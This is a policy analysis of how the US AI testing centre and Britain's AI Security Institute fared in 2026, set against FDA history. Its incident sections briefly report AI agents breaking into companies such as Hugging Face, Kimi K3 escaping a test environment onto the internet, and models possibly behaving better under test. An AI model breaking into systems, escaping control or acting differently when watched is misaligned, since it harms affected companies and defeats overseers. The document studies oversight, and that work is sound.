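The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security." The dispute soon affected the testing centre. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it, but dropped him within days.

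Accounts of Burns's departure differ. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked somebody else. In both accounts, officials rejected a technical expert almost as soon as they had chosen him. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

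On May 5 the government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month the Commerce Department deleted the web page describing them and gave no reason. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* predicted that people would see this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Several officials had publicly questioned giving the government early access to unreleased models, because foreign spies might try to steal them from it. Deleting the page did not cancel the agreements, and two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing new models.

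Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI security on May 21 but rejected the draft hours before the signing. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says he reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Trump signed a weaker version in private twelve days later.

### The June order and the pause in publishing

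*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, EO 14409 (full text in the Federal Register, 2026), gave the government 60 days to set up two things.

- **Secret tests of hacking ability.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would develop classified tests. The director of the NSA would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
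- **A voluntary framework for early access.** A developer could ask whether its model was covered and let the government examine it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government would also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

The 30 days came before the release to trusted partners, so the government could see a model well before the public did. But the order expressly did not authorize any mandatory license. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created one through the order, because it relied on no statute permitting one.

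The order does not mention the testing centre. The three lead agencies had to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, along with several White House officials. The centre's remit covered unclassified evaluations, while the new tests were classified. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order left unclear who would build the tests, so the centre might still have received some of the work. But the NSA had its own AI Security Center, and on June 5 Trump directed the agency to use it to work with industry on the security of advanced AI.

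A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the story as a fight inside the White House over who would review the strongest models and how much the public would see.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the pause. In a letter to two of Trump's advisers, Budd (2026) called NIST's experts a "trusted resource" for American AI companies and asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two bodies to work together.

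The pause was partial. The centre later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, and in July it published joint findings with the British institute on another Chinese model, Kimi K3. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, asked why the centre had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The administration's own plan had requested those findings a year earlier.

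### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two strongest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable was the public version of Mythos. The measure, which the Brennan Center (2026) called a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable, in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the models from the American public as well. The models returned on July 1.

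The decision formally belonged to the Commerce Department, which includes the testing centre. But Transformer describes a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick, who ran the department, seems to have had less influence. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

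The centre apparently tested the model a few days before it went offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. That is probably right, but the tests and discussions were secret, so the centre's findings may have influenced the discussions without outsiders knowing.

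It is also uncertain how far fear of the model drove the decision. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were "not that seriously spooked" and wanted to punish a company they disliked. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, although highly critical of Trump, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If the feud between officials and the company was the main cause, the episode is weak evidence of how governments respond to dangerous AI.

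Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had asked for this instead of the open launch he had planned. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for general release. The centre again had only a peripheral role.

Commentators who agree on little else called the result a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare in October, made a similar case. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles should count as one opinion. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* emphasized that officials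 were intervening company by company without clear rules.

In 1938, the FDA needed a statute, a deadline and a hearing to keep a drug off the market. In June 2026, the government kept two companies' products from the general public. It used an old law against one company and made a request to the other. Officials with access to the president made those decisions, not the government's main technical testers for AI.

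### Break-ins by AI agents

By late July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Much of what the public knew came from the companies. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI said that their voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting and a power to investigate serious incidents. Before 1962, the FDA had also relied on voluntary reports.

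The centre lost its second director of the year in July, when Fall resigned after about three months, although Khanna cites some reports that the White House forced him out. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while keeping his other job. That month NIST also announced a separate program, the AI Technology Evaluation, to grade models in selected areas using data it keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The head of FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for government use, responded to the Hugging Face breach by telling vendors who were slow to fix security flaws to stay out of government, but the centre could not make a comparable threat.

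The centre's best chance to impress the public may have been Kimi K3, because it had helped publish a warning about the model weeks before the model caused alarm. The joint evaluation in July found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In August, according to Khanna's letter, the model escaped from a test environment run by other researchers and reached the open internet.

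Frances Kelsey became famous for something similar, but she had a veto. The centre could not stop anybody from using Kimi K3, whose developer, Moonshot AI, was in China. In the evaluation, the centre also warned about misuse by people, a different danger from a model escaping during a test. The centre shared the credit with the British institute, and it had no permanent leader at the time to explain its work.

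### A framework that nobody outside could read

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework. The tests concerned offensive hacking, and companies could decline to take part (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The government did not say what it would measure or when testing would start (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had a copy, and whether participating companies could also share their models with foreign governments. Conner lists these as open questions, and the answer to the last could affect other countries' testing bodies.

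Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued. Allen (2026) announced the case on September 2 in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides agreed on a narrower request in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

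The government's letter of October 30 included an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes. The index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31 and a draft executive order from May 24, three days after Trump had refused to sign the earlier version. The letter covered the Treasury, the Bureau of Industry and Security and two White House offices, but not NIST.

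This secrecy matters for the reputation of whoever runs the tests. In the 1950s, FDA officials explained in articles and speeches what they expected of drug companies, and outside scientists could judge whether those demands made sense. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. The paper proposes that government-funded research centers act as independent assessors and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The proposal would give NIST a public role but leave the final decision on each model to security agencies.

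In September, after more reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. After meeting their leaders, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", CBS News reported in early October in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its job was to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry. The administration has not said how it will check whether companies keep to the pact.

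In November, the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The article, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also says that the centre had lost staff, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The claim about publishing may be accurate for the autumn, but it leaves out the summer's reports on Chinese models.

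### Who gained authority after each alarm

| Event | Response | Who gained authority | The centre's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April | Executive order of June 2 | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA director designates models | None specified; the order named only NIST, as a consultant |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Export controls, June 12 to July 1 | Commerce formally, Trump's advisers in practice | Apparently tested the model; little visible influence |
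| GPT-5.6, June | Limited release until July 8 | The White House, through requests | Peripheral |
| Break-ins by AI agents, from July | Voluntary pact and Super Intelligence Force | The White House, with companies policing themselves | Staff asked to report informally to a White House office |

The order of events suggests that not every response followed directly from the alarm before it. Trump ordered the framework in June, so the July break-ins cannot explain why it exists, although they made people more interested in reading it. The dispute with Anthropic also began before Mythos. The centre gained no new legal power from any of these events, and it lost some of its freedom to publish.

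### Did the centre lack credibility?

There is some evidence that it did. OpenAI and Anthropic released their 2026 models with documents listing vulnerabilities that outside testers had found. Transformer reported that the documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with several and the American centre with none. The centre may have found less because it had fewer people and less money. It may also have passed its findings to the government without letting the companies publish them.

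Many people who followed the centre's work nevertheless respected it. Budd and Khanna, from opposite parties, both used its evaluations to support their arguments. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI's endorsement should count for somewhat less, because a company has good reason to like a tester that cannot stop it from selling its products, and OpenAI had just experienced a less friendly form of oversight.

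Budd valued the centre for helping American companies and exposing weaknesses in Chinese models, and Khanna's letter was also mostly about Chinese models. Neither man proposed in his letter that the centre decide when an American company could release a product. The FDA had a similar difficulty in 1938, when it lost the contest over advertising.

In Carpenter's terms, the White House was the audience that mattered most in 2026. The way officials dropped Burns suggests that they distrusted the centre's choice of leader, or at least people who had worked at Anthropic. They dropped him in April, before the order and the export controls, so this evidence of distrust doesn't depend on the centre's later lack of power. But distrusting Burns's former employer is different from doubting the centre's science. Officials also kept the centre going, and in July they were reportedly planning to give it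 a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards.

### Law, allies and the size of the incidents

A better explanation is that the centre had technical credibility but lacked a statute and powerful allies. The offices that gained authority already had at least one of these. The Commerce Department could use export-control law, Bessent had the president's attention, and the NSA had staff who could work on secret cyber weapons. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies was legally required to listen to the centre.

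Political allies probably mattered more than a statute. The FDA's statutes did not protect its scientists from political appointees. Bessent and Wiles pressured even the Commerce Department, which had legal power over exports, about how to use that power. A statute would have made the centre's work harder to remove or ignore, but it would not have included Fall in the decision.

The NSA's new role is harder to fit into this explanation. Budd called its cybersecurity expertise "world-class", and a defender of Carpenter could say that the government gave the job to the body with the better reputation. That may be true for hacking, which is the only danger the order's tests cover. But the NSA also had more staff, secure facilities and a legal mission in the field, so we can't tell from this case whether its reputation or its resources mattered more.

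A third possibility is that the incidents were too small to test either theory. Mythos alarmed people because of what it might do. The agents broke into companies' computers, but the reports describe no deaths. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration and required safety review of new drugs only after many people had died.

This objection is convincing for Congress, which passed no major law on AI testing in response, but much less so for the executive branch. Mythos and the models that followed it were enough to make an administration opposed to AI regulation write an order, withdraw two products and delay a third. Those officials had a testing centre available and gave it a minor role. A larger disaster might have changed their minds, but it might also have led them to rely even more on the security agencies and on one another.

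### Would it help to be closer to the White House?

Critics of the informal reporting arrangement told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize the centre's decisions, or that the centre might soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The events of June give the optimistic view some support. People who could reach the president decided what would happen to Anthropic's models, and Politico's list of participants did not include the centre's director. If the centre had reported to the White House, its test results might have been read before the decision.

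But such access is easy to lose. Harvey Wiley won Theodore Roosevelt's support and then lost it over saccharin. An informal arrangement would be even less secure, because the White House could end it without telling anybody. It also would not settle the centre's funding, since Congress decides its regular budget. The centre needs to publish if it wants outsiders to trust it, but the White House had already restricted its publishing.

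### Bills to put the centre into law

In the last week of June, the House Science Committee worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre and its current duties into law. The bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed the committee to authorize. Supporters tried to add more, but the rules blocked their amendments. The bill would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it new powers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill could help the centre do its present work "maybe a little bit better".

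Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a larger plan, the Great American AI Act, which would authorize $100 million for the centre. It would also move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private organizations to audit AI models. Leading developers would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its advice. The draft had little chance of passing in this Congress because it restricted state AI laws too broadly for most Democrats. As of July, its sponsors had not introduced it as a whole and were trying to pass parts of it separately.

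Some members of Congress preferred to give the government powers without first building up the centre. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced by August, were early attempts to deal with dangerous models and with the president's control over them. An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

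In early November the Associated Press still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, so the proposed increase had not taken effect. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Bullock expects Congress to act in short bursts. He told Transformer that nothing may happen for a while, until "some scary thing happens" or people get hurt, and then there might be a lot of interest in strengthening the centre. If he is right, the drafts already in circulation could matter as much as Kefauver's did in 1962. Congress could also adopt those drafts but give the work to another department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote business may conflict with testing for safety.

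## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no more power to block a model than the American centre, but it has far more money. OpenAI and Anthropic have credited it in their safety documents with finding weaknesses in their models. In September 2026 the White House asked both companies to keep new models from the institute, which had no legal power to obtain them.

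### Money and people

Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute took its present name on February 14, 2025. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think tank's survey from 2024, reports that within 81 days of naming its leaders, the institute had recruited researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI labs. It also hired Jade Leung, now its chief technology officer, from OpenAI.

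The institute recruited these people although it paid less than private companies (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that it succeeded because of early political support, freedom to operate, funding and talent. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that it had more than a hundred technical experts by October 2026. According to Transformer, the institute's total staff in July was more than three times that of the American centre.

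Comparisons of the two budgets give very different ratios, depending on the year and on which American money they count.

| Comparison | UK AISI | American centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | At least £100 million in initial investment | $10 million for one year | About 13, but the periods differ |
| 2026, all funds | Just under $90 million | About $15 million | Almost 6 |
| 2026, without the technology loan | Just under $90 million | $10 million | Between 8 and 9 |

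The 2024 figures come from CFG. For 2026, Transformer gave the American figures and the ratio of almost six, which implies a British budget of roughly £65 million. So "six times" and "eight times" can both be right for the same year. The gap will probably grow because the British government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years of funding at the current rate, though the government may spread it over a longer period.

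### How it tests models

The institute combines three methods, described in *Our First Year* by Ilott and Leung, its leaders at the time. In automated tests, a model answers hundreds of questions, which gives a quick reading of what it can do. Specialists in a particular threat then work through realistic scenarios with the model and try to get dangerous help from it. In the slowest method, which resembles a randomized trial, ordinary users such as novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and researchers measure whether the AI makes them better at it.

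By late 2024 the institute had tested 16 models, and CEPA more recently counted over 30. Ilott and Leung insisted the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorsed a model as safe. They also said it could not publish every result because some were too sensitive.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in the model's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI fixed all of them before the release, according to CEPA. In April 2026 the institute was the only body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for a safety evaluation, and within a week it publicly warned that the model could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. In July it worked with the American centre to evaluate Kimi K3.

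CEPA's article is an opinion piece by a Google policy fellow, and the institute tests Google's models, so the article's praise deserves some caution. The developers' own documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable are better evidence. They credit the institute with finding several weaknesses, though the companies did not have to name it. The companies may have done so partly to look careful, but that would only work if their readers respected the institute.

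### Who respects it

Some AI companies told CFG that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work, rather than because it was first. This evidence is anecdotal and dates from 2024, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind have all since given the institute models before release, which takes staff time and creates some risk of a leak. In return they get advice from people who, CEPA points out, can use secret national security information that the companies lack.

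The institute began under a Conservative government and has kept its funding under Labour. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. Transformer concluded that the institute had more influence inside its government than the American centre did, partly because it worked closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. These ties make it harder to tell whether ministers value the institute for its science or for its connections.

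The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, has called the AI Security Institute's work "world-leading". Other testers' use of its software is stronger evidence of its reputation among researchers. The institute gave away Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States. This gives the institute a small amount of what Carpenter calls conceptual power, because people who adopt Inspect also adopt some of the institute's ideas about how to test a model. The institute has started to shape testing methods without a veto, whereas the FDA shaped the methods of drug trials mostly after it had one.

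Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. But the events of September 2026 showed that foreign governments can admire the institute and still decline to share things with it.

The wider public shows little sign of having an opinion of the institute. When a company fixes a weakness before release, nobody is hurt and newspapers have little to report. Frances Kelsey's work was just as little known until thalidomide's victims abroad showed what she had prevented.

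### Seventeen days without new models

Early in September 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5.1 model to a group of American organizations but not to the institute. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models. The institute would not get early access to these models either, according to reports summarized in Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

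The reason, Politico reported on September 24, was that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the British until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Nobody in these reports criticized the institute's work.

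The White House dropped the request 17 days after Politico's story, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day, the British government announced that the institute was testing the latest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The wording suggests the two governments had negotiated. The institute's reputation may have helped, but so may Britain's long intelligence partnership with the United States.

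The episode shows that the institute has to wait when a developer refuses access. If the model is on public sale, the institute can still test it, as it regularly does with other public models, but too late to have faults fixed before release. If the company gives the model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the institute may not get to test it at all.

### Has it changed any releases?

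The institute has made some models safer, most clearly GPT-5. No developer is publicly known to have postponed or canceled a release because of the institute's findings. Anthropic did keep Mythos from the public, but it had made that decision before the institute published its warning.

Private conversations between the institute and AI developers could have delayed model releases without outsiders hearing about it. Much of the FDA's power is also hidden, but drug companies hold back because they fear a refusal. An AI developer can ignore the institute and still release its model on schedule, so there is less reason to assume that the institute has a large hidden effect.

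### British law in December 2026

In his October speech, Narayan praised the factory inspectors Britain first appointed in 1833, after earlier laws to protect child workers had failed because nobody could enforce them. The institute, by contrast, has experts but no law for them to enforce.

Labour promised binding rules for the most advanced models in its 2024 election manifesto. Later that year Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called "a critical step" toward the power and independence it needed. Two years later the institute still has no statutory right to access a model.

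The incidents of summer 2026 made the subject more urgent. Early in September, ministers were considering powers to restrict AI systems that seriously threatened national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). In October, the government said it would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. It also had the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre study how to respond if AI agents caused a major incident.

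On October 19 the government proposed adding a clause on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already well advanced in Parliament. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause's purpose as understanding how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations and a consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause could reach much further. If a power company or data center relied on a model, Smith argues, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier wherever it was based, inspect the developer, make it test its models and punish it if it refused. Smith opposes the clause and so had reason to stress how far it could reach. Its actual reach will depend on the regulations.

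The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords will examine the Commons' changes on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

Even if the bill passes in its broadest form, it will not be a general law on advanced AI. The members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made this point on November 18 in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They called the institute's work "invaluable" and listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, compulsory incident reports and any power to stop a release. They wanted the government to fill all ten.

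The committee wrote that decisions about which risks are acceptable "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Parliament made a similar choice in 1968, when it gave drug licensing to ministers rather than to their expert advisers. So the institute may help to win a strong British law without holding the main power under it. The incidents have so far brought the institute money and new tasks. Its standing probably helped, since ministers could have given the work to the National Cyber Security Centre alone.

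### Does needing access make it too gentle?

A tester that embarrasses a company may not receive that company's next model. The institute therefore has a reason to soften its findings, or to raise them privately and accept a weak response. Voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee any action "when public and company safety assessments differ," as the committee pointed out.

There is no public evidence that the institute has held back for this reason. CEPA reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and the companies kept sending it models afterwards. The companies also benefit from hearing about a weakness before criminals find it. They did withhold models in September, but at the request of their own government, and none of the reports linked this to a harsh finding.

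This record is less reassuring than it looks, because the institute's toughest public findings were fairly safe to publish. Anthropic had already called Mythos too dangerous to release, so the institute's warning matched the company's own. Kimi K3 came from a Chinese developer, and criticizing it was unlikely to upset American developers. OpenAI fixed the faults in GPT-5, which made both the company and the institute look good. A harder test would be publishing a serious weakness that a major American developer disputed and refused to fix. Since the institute keeps some results secret, the public might never learn of such a dispute.

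A legal right of access would reduce the pressure but might be hard to use. The committee noted that American and Chinese firms, outside British jurisdiction, make most of the strongest models. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model there, but a developer might respond by releasing it in Britain late or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had already delayed or withheld 7 percent of models in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the European Union, which has a binding AI law. The difference suggests that stricter rules may lead companies to delay or withhold more models, though four percentage points is a small increase.

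Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to turn Inspect into an industry standard, help set requirements for private testing firms and do more research on how to verify developers' claims about their models. No company or foreign government could stop this work by withholding a model. But the institute would still need early access to tell ministers what an unreleased model could do.

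## Must an AI testing body earn credibility before an incident?

The British institute won the respect of AI developers and other testers within three years, although it could not compel any of them to cooperate. Specialists also respected the FDA before it could veto new drugs. This similarity suggests that AI testing bodies could earn credibility now and expect to gain authority when something goes wrong, but the FDA's history supports only a weaker version of that plan.

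### The argument from the FDA

In full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. The FDA had earned the trust of important audiences before Congress gave it gatekeeping power in 1938 and strengthened that power in 1962.
2. That trust helped to cause both decisions.
3. The same disasters would have led to weaker laws, or to none, in a country without a trusted agency.
4. Legislators will respond to an AI disaster roughly as they responded to the drug disasters.
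5. An AI testing body can earn similar trust before a major incident.
6. Therefore an AI testing body must earn credibility before an incident if it is to gain authority from one.

It is largely true that the FDA had earned trust before Congress expanded its powers, although the Welch scandal damaged its standing two years before the 1962 amendments. There is less evidence that this trust caused Congress's decisions, because the FDA had no serious rival for drug review in 1938 or 1962. West Germany's slow response to thalidomide and the failure to regulate supplements after the L-tryptophan deaths show that a disaster is often not enough to bring about reform. But reformers in both cases also lacked a suitable bill, so a lack of trust may not explain these outcomes.

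Even if all five premises were true, they would not justify the word "must", because another agency might not need the trust that helped the FDA. There are three separate claims to consider: that credibility is necessary for new authority, that it decides who receives the authority and on what terms, and that it merely improves a body's chances of receiving it.

### Is credibility necessary?

An agency does not have to earn credibility before an incident to be given strong powers. Congress gave such powers to the Transportation Security Administration and a new audit regulator before anyone could judge their work. In 2007 it strengthened the FDA when the agency's approval ratings were close to their lowest.

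Airport screening is easier to learn than judging an advanced AI model, but the British institute recruited experts within three months of naming its leaders. With enough money and political support, a government could probably recruit as quickly after a disaster, although the new staff would need time to build secure facilities and agree on methods.

### Does it decide who gets the power?

The American centre is a hard case for this claim. In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* reported that the centre's rigorous evaluations had "earned strong credibility with industry and government stakeholders". The memo argued for a much larger budget for the centre, so its praise deserves somewhat less weight, but the alarms of 2026, a year later, could not have influenced it. When the alarms came, the White House gave the important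 decisions to other offices and told the centre to pause its public reports, which shows that a government can pass over a respected testing body and also stop it from adding to its reputation.

Congress has been considering several ways to divide authority over AI, and these give a better idea of what credibility might bring.

| Proposal in 2026 | Main power | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Ted Lieu's "kill switch" bill, July | Ordering a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies | Department of Homeland Security |
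| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Demanding proof of precautions; blocking the release of some unsafe models | Perhaps the commerce secretary for the demands; negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, October | Setting safety standards and testing models against them | NIST for the standards; government and private groups for the tests; enforcement undecided |
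| Senator Todd Young's bill, S 3952 | Writing voluntary testing standards | The testing centre at NIST |

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the shutdown power. In mid-September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described the commerce secretary's proposed role, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported the blocking power and the dispute over tests. The other two proposals appear in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

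In these plans, technical experts write the standards and departments run by political appointees get the strongest powers. Britain's Medicines Act divided the work in much the same way. Credibility may therefore matter more to a body that wants to influence the rules than to one that wants to enforce them. An aide to Cantwell's committee thought the tests might also be divided by expertise, with national security specialists testing whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon and a private group testing whether AI agents deceive their operators.

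Historical evidence is stronger that credibility affects the terms of a law. The British drug committee's informal methods shaped the Medicines Act, and in 1962 Congress let the FDA decide what counted as an adequate trial. If other people already use a testing body's methods, legislators can copy them.

### Credibility helps, but powers help to build it

None of this contradicts the weakest claim, that credibility improves a body's chances. That claim is hard to refute, since almost any agency would rather face a crisis with a good reputation than a bad one. To be useful, it needs an estimate of how much credibility helps and how long it takes to build.

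The FDA earned most of its early reputation over three decades by using its powers under the 1906 Act. The American AI centre had existed for less than two and a half years when Anthropic announced Mythos, and neither it nor the British institute had comparable powers. Wiley's early fame and the British institute's reputation show that a body can earn respect without legal powers, but Wiley had two decades to do it.

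### What approval regulation needs

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) consider whether AI regulation should copy the FDA at all. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing linked to a regulator's veto. A rule that only requires companies to report test results does not qualify, because it gives the regulator no veto.

A regulator usually wants more evidence than a firm would collect for itself, so a firm that needs its approval runs more tests. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company will need approval again and has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. AI developers release new models often, so this incentive would probably work on them too.

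Carpenter and Ezell group the conditions for such a system under scope, observability and enforceability.

**Scope** concerns what the regulator approves and whom it regulates. A drug is a particular molecule, and doctors can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. But other companies can change an AI model by retraining it slightly or connecting it to software that lets it do more, and either change may make it more dangerous. The regulator would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, and whether test results for the original still apply. The firm that sells a service built on the model may also know much less about it than the original developer.

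A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anybody, but thieves could steal an unreleased model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval before training a model as well as before releasing it.

**Observability** concerns whether tests reveal the danger and whether the regulator can see the tests. Drug reviewers know that many medicines can damage the liver, and a trial lets them measure the damage and estimate its probability. AI researchers may be able to name a possible harm but not estimate its probability, and there may be harms nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to the stress tests that regulators apply to banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might also behave better during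 a test than in ordinary use.

Monitoring companies takes a large staff. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and no similar workforce exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles to get companies to finish the studies they owe. By 2013, companies had completed only 26 of 85 follow-up studies required for drugs approved in 2008.

Enforceability depends on catching firms that avoid the system. Training an advanced model takes enormous computing power, so regulators might detect an unreported project through the data centers it uses. A small number of large developers would also be easier to watch than hundreds of small ones. But companies could move their work to countries with weaker rules, and a dangerous model released abroad could still cause harm at home.

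Carpenter and Ezell think the two greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI are the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of accepted indicators of catastrophic risk. They do not conclude that such regulation is impossible, and they take no position on whether it would be desirable.

### Which obstacles remain in 2026

| Condition | Problem in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
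| A clear definition of the product | No good measure of which models are risky; modified models blur the line | Mostly unsolved; the NSA's director designates covered models, but the public cannot see how |
| Identifiable firms | Uncertain whether a few large developers would dominate | Largely met for the strongest American models, which come from a few companies |
| Tests that measure the danger | No accepted indicators of catastrophic risk | Better; the British institute has tested dozens of models, but there is no public standard for "safe" |
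| Access to firms and their tests | Companies shared little and had reasons to hide problems | Better in practice, but still voluntary |
| Control of unapproved models | Developers could work unseen or abroad | Unsolved for foreign models such as Kimi K3 |

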